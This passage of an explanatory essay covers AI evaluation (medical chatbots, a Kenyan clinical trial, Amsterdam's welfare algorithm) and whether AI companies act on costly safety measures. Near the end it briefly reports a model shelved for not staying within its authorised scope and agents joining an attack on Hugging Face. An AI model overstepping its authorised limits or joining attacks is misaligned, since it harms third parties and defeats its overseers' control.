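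Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the amount of code, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise Y by only 26%. The company would gain more from making reviews faster.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps had become more common overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps did not attract even a modest audience. The data cannot show whether these apps are poor or people need more time to discover them.

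The study was not a randomised trial, so developers who adopted AI may have been about to get busier anyway, although the researchers found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger. A study of 160,000 developers, published with the dataset *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and has raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%, a much smaller effect than Demirer and colleagues found. The 3.6% is the gain from the AI use the researchers detected, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured how things changed for developers who adopted the tools.

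### Medical chatbots and their users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge medical scenarios with a chatbot's help. 1,298 British adults read descriptions of symptoms, then had to name conditions that might explain them and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

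When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

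Several problems in the conversations kept the models' knowledge from reaching users. In more than half of a sample of 30, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition only about two-thirds of the time. When they did, users often failed to pick it out, because only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

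Medical benchmarks and simulated patients would have given little warning of this. The models often scored over 80% on exam questions about conditions on which their users scored under 20%. When another language model played the patient, the results were better than those with people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and people in real pain might describe theirs more carefully. Some of the newer tests do not address these limitations because they again use written cases. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, gave 50 written cases to six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*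 used 60 cases to test a health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026, and found that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. In a report by Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that people are supposed to ask the chatbot follow-up questions and give it more context, instead of relying on a single reply. That objection to the test is fair, but conversation made the results worse in the trial by Bean and colleagues. John Mafi, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who is quoted in the same report, wants a controlled trial before such a product goes into general use.

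### A trial with real patients

A trial in Kenya shows that companies and researchers can run such a study quickly, but that its result can be hard to interpret. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) worked with 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat most of the patients, to use medical records software with or without advice from a language model. They enrolled 9,691 patients in under three months. The model's advice cost about four US cents per patient.

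Experts who reviewed a sample of the notes gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the AI advice. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of these officers' patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose officers didn't have the advice. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the advice, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. It is therefore unclear from the trial whether the advice helped patients, but a large benefit or a large harm is unlikely.

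The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, which can happen because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, officers with the AI advice saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advice cuts failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.5% at a clinic with healthier ones. If officers with the advice see 1,000 patients at the first clinic and 200 at the second, they have 31 failures in 1,200, or 2.6%. If officers without it see 200 and 1,000, they have 18 failures in 1,200, or 1.5%. The group with the advice then has a higher overall failure rate, even though the advice reduced failures at both clinics.

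Hospital admissions and deaths matter more than the quality of notes, but they were so rare that detecting a modest difference would have taken more than 100,000 patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the AI and outcomes that mean more to patients. Better notes are easy to attribute to the software, but a health service that judged the software by them would be assuming that better notes lead to better health. In the Kenyan trial, the notes clearly improved, but there was no clear improvement in health.

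### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Amsterdam tested a system called Smart Check to see whether a city could evaluate an algorithm for fairness as well as accuracy. City staff check welfare applications for errors and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people's homes. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped that an algorithm would flag fewer people and be right more often. It had reason to be careful, because the Dutch state had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud and nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

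The city followed most of the standard advice on responsible AI, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It chose a type of model that let staff inspect its reasoning, trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and used 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out gender, nationality and age. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists several impact assessments and states that three employees would be involved before anyone lost a benefit. The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables but opposed the project itself. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

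Officials then tested the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

As with the COMPAS scores, conclusions about bias depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calculates that the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged and 33.3% of the non-Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the first measure, the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted the groups to bear an equal burden of needless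 investigations. It gave some past cases more weight in training until the gap between the groups had almost disappeared.

In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had but was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

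Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for flagging too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Suppose the model's scores were accurate for data in which half the cases merit investigation, and that the true share among applicants is 7%. The city flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. At that score, the real odds are

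(0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.096,

which is a probability of about 9%, not 56%. A higher threshold would have fixed this, but would not explain why the bias reversed.

Chance might explain some of the gap. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, the gap would be 22%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, that probability would be about 5%. A longer pilot could have settled this, but the model would have wrongly flagged more people.

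Accounts of how the city made the comparison also differ. The Pulitzer Center's article describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports, which took part in the same investigation, says the model had replaced the caseworkers. If so, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results, which may have involved different kinds of applicants.

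### Disagreement over the Amsterdam result

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm to the city council. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted perhaps another year to improve the model. Although Smart Check had failed as a way of finding errors in applications, the pilot had worked as a test because the city found the problem and withdrew the system before putting it into long-term use.

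Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thought stopping was not a neutral choice, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. This is a strong objection if the aim is to reduce wrongful investigations. An outcome evaluation compares a new system with the existing one, so bias in the new system is a reason to reject it only if the existing one is better or the city can find a third option. One option was to correct the caseworkers' bias, but the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it.

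Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the project before the results came in because he thought it wrong to judge applicants by data about other people's past behaviour. No test result could have answered that objection. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council had distrusted the system from the start, but said that the old process was discriminatory too. City council member Elisabeth IJmker asked what else the city could have done with the money, roughly €535,000, such as hiring people to talk to recipients. Berkers compares Smart Check with caseworkers, while IJmker compares it with everything else the city could have paid for.

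### What EU law requires

Amsterdam did much of this before the law required it. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to assess risky uses of personal data in advance. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for welfare benefits. Before using such a system, a public body must register it and assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what the public body will do if something goes wrong. The provider must monitor how the system performs in use.

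These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not require anyone to compare outcomes with and without the system, so a city could comply fully and still not know whether its algorithm was better than its caseworkers.

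### An evaluation plan for a symptom chatbot

The health service from the start of this section could plan a fuller evaluation. Patients would describe their symptoms to the chatbot, which would advise them to look after themselves, see a doctor or go to hospital. Today they ring a nurse. Many people could gain or lose from the change, including some who never use the chatbot:

| Who is affected | What might change | What to measure |
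|---|---|---|
| Patients who use the chatbot | Whether they get suitable care in time | Treatment failures within 14 days, judged by doctors who do not know whether the patient's clinic has the chatbot |
| Patients who can't or won't use it | How easily they can reach a nurse | Waiting times on the telephone line, and the same treatment failures |
| Other patients at the hospital | Waits, if the chatbot sends too many people there | Emergency visits that needed no emergency treatment |
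| Nurses and doctors | Workload and the kind of cases they see | Hours worked, and interviews |

It is important to measure unnecessary visits as well as treatment failures, because a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target (Goodhart's law). A chatbot judged only on treatment failures could score well by sending everyone to hospital, since it would never miss an emergency.

The service could offer the chatbot at 20 of 40 clinics, chosen at random, and leave the nurse line unchanged at the rest. The comparison should include everyone who contacts a clinic with a new symptom, not only chatbot users, who may be younger or less ill. Assigning whole clinics also captures the chatbot's effects on other patients, which researchers would miss if they compared users and non-users at the same clinic.

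Suppose treatment fails for 6% of patients now and the service wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%. With independent patients, it would need about 8,150 in each group. But patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. With k clinics in a group and m patients from each, the data are worth

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent patients, where ρ measures the resemblance. With 20 clinics, 1,000 patients from each and a ρ of 0.001, this comes to about 10,000, which is enough. If ρ were 0.005, 20 clinics could never be worth more than 4,000 however many patients they saw, and the service would have to recruit more clinics.

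The service would also set limits that apply however much the average outcome improves. For example, it might require that the chatbot not tell more people with emergencies to stay at home than the nurses do, and that no group, such as people who speak little English, does noticeably worse than before. The service has to choose these groups carefully. Amsterdam did not check how its system treated applicants with children, and Lighthouse Reports found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

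Rare harms are the hardest to rule out. If the chatbot handles n emergencies without a mistake, the service can be 95% confident that the chatbot's true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take 3,000 emergencies in a row without a mistake. If 2% of conversations concern emergencies, that means 150,000 conversations, so monitoring has to continue after the trial. The researcher Hilde Weerts makes a similar point in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, saying that it is only really possible to establish discrimination once it has happened. The service can reduce the danger by first letting volunteers try the chatbot on invented symptoms, with a nurse checking its advice before anyone acts on it.

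Checks by professionals need testing too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 doctors used a model without being warned that it sometimes gave wrong answers. They became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have. The service could slip a few known errors into the nurses' checks and count how many they catch.

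An independent panel of doctors, statisticians and patients would monitor the results, with the power to publish them and to switch the chatbot off. The power to publish matters because evaluators may otherwise need the company's approval. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its test of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

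The service should announce in advance what would end the deployment. The panel could suspend the chatbot at once if it broke either limit. After the trial, the service would withdraw the chatbot if the results could not rule out a rise in treatment failures of one percentage point, or if the chatbot had neither reduced failures nor saved staff time. The service should also set a date for this decision, because returning to the old system will be hard once it has dismissed its nurses.

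The chatbot's developers might object that they will have replaced the model by the time the results appear. The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in three months, but its results came out almost a year later. The panel could report within weeks of the last follow-up, and the service could keep the same model until then. Afterwards, each update would go through the volunteer stage again, and a few clinics would keep the nurse line as a continuing comparison. This would delay improvements, which is a real drawback if a newer model is much safer.

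### How the five positions would change the plan

Someone who measures success by market value might let each clinic choose between chatbots and see which ones it keeps paying for. That would cost less than a trial, and clinics would notice if a product wasted their nurses' time. But patients often cannot tell good medical advice from bad, so even a defender of markets has reason to want the data on treatment failures. She might then write a contract that pays the supplier more when failures fall.

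Those who want better measures would start by testing the 14-day measure. Patients who give up and stay at home, for example, would not appear in the records as failures, so the researchers could ring a random sample of patients to find them. Computer scientists who treat objectives as uncertain would expect the table to leave something out. They would want the chatbot to ask questions and pass doubtful cases to a nurse, and the panel to revise the list of outcomes every few months.

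Defenders of fair procedures would argue that patients and staff should choose the outcomes and limits, and might need the power to refuse the system altogether. Amsterdam's Participation Council lacked that power because it could only advise. These defenders would also insist on asking the people affected instead of the general public. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports research finding that people who don't receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers reward accurate guesses.

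Philosophers who reject a single scale would object to any formula that combined the table's results into one score. Suppose the chatbot slightly reduced treatment failures, but some older patients missed the nurse who used to ask how they were. These philosophers would want the panel to report both results separately and the health service to explain its choice to the patients it left worse off.

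## Whether companies act on measures that cost them money

The panel in the evaluation plan could switch off the health service's chatbot even if the supplier lost money. Most AI products have no such panel, so the company selling the product decides what to do with an unwelcome result, and it may earn more by ignoring it. Some people expect competition to drive out any company that gives up profit. Others think that reputation, law, staff and owners give managers enough freedom to act on a better measure.

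### How much room a company has

Each expectation can be right about some companies. In the earlier example, feed A earned $10 million a year and feed B, which was better for society, earned $8 million. Suppose investors keep their money in a company as long as it earns at least $7 million a year. The company can then run feed B without losing them. But if new rivals reduce each feed's earnings by $3 million, feed A earns $7 million and feed B earns $5 million, so the company has to switch to feed A or lose its investors.

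Feed B may also save money that this calculation leaves out. If fewer resignations by engineers and fewer lawsuits by users each save $1 million a year, feed B earns $7 million after all. Friedman would not object to a manager who chose it for those reasons. Some owners might also accept less than $7 million, as Hart and Zingales think many shareholders would if asked.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems in companies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They report that startups find it harder than large technology companies to support responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Staff at small firms saw the point of checking for bias but had little time for it while the firm was struggling to survive. This fits the first expectation. But large, profitable companies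 also put other priorities ahead of this work, so thin margins cannot be the whole explanation.

### What practitioners report

More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe understaffed teams, deadlines set by product developers, and resistance from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

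The review is good evidence that the problem is common, but it does not show how often companies choose the money. Its count does not mean that three-quarters of them do. Most of the studies rely on interviews, with an average of 27 people in each. Only two used controlled experiments, and just nine included anyone from Asia. People frustrated with their employer may be more willing to talk to researchers, though others may be afraid to.

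It also found improvement. In studies from before 2023, practitioners often tested for fairness only when one colleague pushed for it or a scandal forced them to. More recent studies describe established procedures and specialist jobs, and some companies now make documenting how models perform part of their employees' performance targets.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Eleven interviewees volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their official jobs. Employers most commonly judged interviewees on work that generated revenue, and those in product teams often had to translate their results into clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave). Most said their organisations acted only when the press or regulators pushed them. Some used that pressure in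 meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out about a problem.

### Who chooses the metric

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), Madaio, Egede and colleagues asked 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies to plan tests comparing a system's performance across groups of people, such as speakers of different dialects. One team made software that suggests text as people type. Its company often judged features by how much people used them, but a team member told the researchers that "usage is not a success metric". The team had developed new measures of the quality of its suggestions and of how bad the worst failures were.

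Another team built a fraud detector for companies that run money-transfer services. Its technical manager said that the customer defines the best metric. The customers were the transfer companies, and nobody consulted the people whose payments the system might wrongly block. The fraud specialists wanted the strictest possible model, but the business side wanted a more flexible one, and the team gave in to the business side. That may have helped people making legitimate payments, since a more flexible model flags fewer of those payments. Commercial pressure can benefit the people a system affects, but here that depended on a company's interests happening to match theirs.

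For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Interviewees often talked about "North Star" metrics, the main numbers a company wants its teams to improve, such as revenue or monthly users. One had heard that if the chief executive made ethics or fairness one of those metrics, it would change everything.

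The standard of proof was also uneven. An intern at a company that depended on engagement had to look for evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that convincing. Without it, the company kept increasing engagement, and nobody had to prove that this was harmless. Frequent reorganisations made evidence harder to gather. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier projects had tried.

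Clearer metrics would remove one obstacle to acting on fairness measures. When ethics workers recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews across 23 countries, recommends that developers agree with stakeholders on definitions of fairness and matching metrics. But an agreed threshold does not give a team the time or authority to meet it. In *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), Smith, Burke and Fiesler interviewed 21 specialists and found that they settled for satisfactory results instead of the best ones because of competing interests, lack of power and the need to win colleagues' support.

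### The case for a business case

Many ethics workers therefore present their proposals as ways to make or save money. One person whom Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offers to help them make a better product. Several people who spoke to Rakova and colleagues argued that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterward.

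Suppose a fix costs $200,000 now, and the company will lose $2 million if it launches without the fix and the public finds out. The fix pays for itself if the chance of exposure is above 10%. A manager can approve it for that reason without sharing anyone's view of fairness, and her successor has the same reason to keep it, whereas a project that depends on one sympathetic manager may end when she changes jobs.

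Calculating a feared loss can also show that there is none. Some product teams assumed that making a model fairer would make it less accurate or reduce revenue. A trust and safety employee told Ali and colleagues that he often heard this worry but had not seen the models get worse.

Customers and laws can give companies a stronger financial reason to act on measures that cost them money. In studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers asked for it. In four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, practitioners always ranked privacy first, though the rest of the ranking varied. The reviewers connect this with existing privacy regulation, which gives companies a reason to protect privacy even if their managers don't care about it.

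### The case against it

A business case includes only the harm that costs the company money. If the people affected are unlikely to reach a journalist or a lawyer, the chance of exposure in the example might be 2%. The company's expected loss is then $40,000, so it saves money by skipping the $200,000 fix, even if the fault costs users $5 million.

Some teams in the study by Madaio and colleagues considered how much bad publicity a failure might cause when they decided whom to test for. A chatbot developer wanted to catch offensive replies before users posted them and they went viral, an approach that does little for people who don't use social media. Almost every team worked for an organisation that ranked markets by commercial importance. One product manager worried that people whose languages were prioritised last might get a useful feature two years late and fall further behind.

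Financial arguments can also change what a company does in the name of ethics. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only when they suited the business. An earlier study by Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners who lacked resources attached fairness work to existing requirements, such as privacy assessments, but worried that doing so compromised the fairness work.

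The two sides agree more than they seem to. A business case is a good reason to act, and an advocate who refuses to make one when it exists may get nothing done. The objection applies when a company treats the lack of a business case as proof that the problem does not matter. Taxes and liability can make this situation less common by making harm to outsiders expensive for the company.

### Facebook's experiment in 2020

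In most of these studies the companies are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what happened. Facebook is one well-documented exception. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times report, described experiments the company called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad.

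Facebook engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed. The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched how often people did so, a measure the company called sessions. According to an internal summary, the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", which prompted the team to try a different approach.

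The second version covered more posts but moved each one down less. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first, but it did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. So the company did act on the measure, but only up to the point where visits began to fall.

Facebook's spokesman replied that the company never changes the News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no power over decisions. Neither point contradicts the internal summary, which gives the fall in sessions as the reason for trying again. But the article does not report how much sessions fell or how much the first version reduced unpleasant posts. If it had cut visits by a tenth to remove a few such posts, many people would have made the same choice as Facebook.

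The fall in visits may reflect a real loss to users as well as to Facebook. The survey asked people about the world rather than about themselves, and someone may enjoy a post that she thinks is bad for everyone else. Deciding whether the first version was better would have required measuring both the loss to users and the benefit to other people, and a count of sessions measures neither.

Money does not fully explain other decisions in the same report. After the presidential election in November 2020, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's scores for the quality of news publishers, although the effect on time spent was unclear. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but an executive said it was always temporary. According to people who knew of the discussions, policy executives blocked a tool that would have told users they had interacted with false news, because they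 feared it would mostly notify people who shared stories from right-wing sites. The executive disputed this and said the tool had not worked as well as hoped. Facebook had also accepted a fall in use when it changed its feed in 2018, though it may have expected to gain in the long run.

### Benefit corporations, a foundation and a trust

A company's founders can try to protect decisions to act on measures that cost it money by changing who controls the company and what duties its directors have, and to whom. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which can make profits for shareholders but also commit to a stated public benefit. Delaware's General Corporation Law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and that public benefit.

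This allows directors to do more than it requires of them. The law protects their decision on how to balance the three interests if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a choice that a person of sound judgement could approve. That protection covers directors who delay a profitable model to make it safer and, in most circumstances, directors who release it. Jensen's complaint about managers with several goals applies here, because directors can defend almost any choice by pointing to one of the three interests.

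OpenAI has a further layer of control. Nolan reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the operating company, and that the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed this arrangement before it took effect in October 2025. California's attorney general said he had secured commitments that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose and that safety would have priority. Delaware's attorney general went further in her Statement of No Objection, under which the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security. Several non-profit groups thought OpenAI already put releasing products ahead of safety, so they had wanted the two officials to block the restructuring.

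In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic described how trustees with no financial stake in the company choose some of its directors. The number they choose was to grow over time to a majority of the board.

| Arrangement | What it can change | Who can enforce or alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Lets directors put public benefit ahead of profit, and requires them to consider it | Shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing duty (a holding worth $2 million can be enough in a listed company) |
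| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and can remove the operating company's directors | The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appoints and can remove some of Anthropic's directors | The company and certain long-standing shareholders can enforce it, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent |

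None of these arrangements lets a user, or a person harmed by someone else's use, sue because the directors struck the wrong balance. Microsoft could sue OpenAI on those grounds because it received a stake of about 27% in the restructuring, but it also profits when OpenAI sells more. Public officials have less reason to favour profit, but they would have to learn about a decision in time and be willing to go to court. The foundation and the trust can act sooner by replacing directors, so this power is most useful if they get the results of safety tests and other evaluations before a launch.

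### Two decisions in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

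This looks like the effect of competition that the first expectation predicts. Being a public benefit corporation with a trust did not prevent it, and the pledge was a policy the company itself could change. But one argument for the change does not depend on profit. If one careful developer stops and less careful ones carry on, the public may face the same danger, and the careful developer loses its influence over how the technology develops. The argument is plausible, but any company could use it to excuse doing almost anything its rivals do. It would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance what its rivals would have to do for it to pause.

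In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests. If the report is accurate, OpenAI acted on an unfavourable measurement and gave up or postponed some revenue.

However, a company interested only in profit might have made the same decision. Businesses do not want to buy a model that does things they have not authorised, and an accident could cost OpenAI far more than a late launch. Another failure would have been especially damaging because METR had reported in August that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face in July. The decision is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI can stop a release than that it would stop one if the harm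 fell on people who could not hurt its business.

### What a record over time would show

One decision can leave considerable doubt about whether a company cares only about profit. Suppose a company that does takes the apparently costly option in 20% of conflicts between revenue and benefit, because reputation or law sometimes makes it profitable, while a company that gives real weight to benefit takes it in 60%. An observer who initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind should raise the probability that it gives weight to benefit from 50% to 75% after seeing it take the apparently costly option once, or lower it to 33% after seeing it take the other option once.

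Twenty decisions would tell her much more. If the company took the costly option in 12 of them, the odds that it gives weight to benefit would be

(0.6/0.2)¹² × (0.4/0.8)⁸ ≈ 2,076 to 1.

This assumes the decisions are independent and that she sees all of them. If the company publicised 12 sacrifices and kept quiet about 48 other conflicts in which it chose the money, its full record would be exactly what she should expect from a company that cares only about profit.

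A useful record would start before anyone knows how a decision will turn out. Whenever one option did better on a test of benefit or safety but another was forecast to bring in more revenue, staff would write down both results, the expected cost, the final choice and who made it. An outside auditor would check the entries against launch records and employees' accounts, because a company could otherwise leave out conflicts or exaggerate what its good decisions cost. Companies could keep trade secrets out of the published version and still report the number of conflicts, the range of costs and the choices.

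The size of each sacrifice matters as well as the number of sacrifices. A company might accept every loss below 0.1% of revenue and refuse every loss above 1%. Its many small sacrifices would then be a poor guide to what it would do about a serious problem. The record should also cover years of weak sales, when investors are less patient. OpenAI and Anthropic are both benefit corporations and differ in many other ways, so researchers would also need records from ordinary corporations to find out whether legal form makes a difference.
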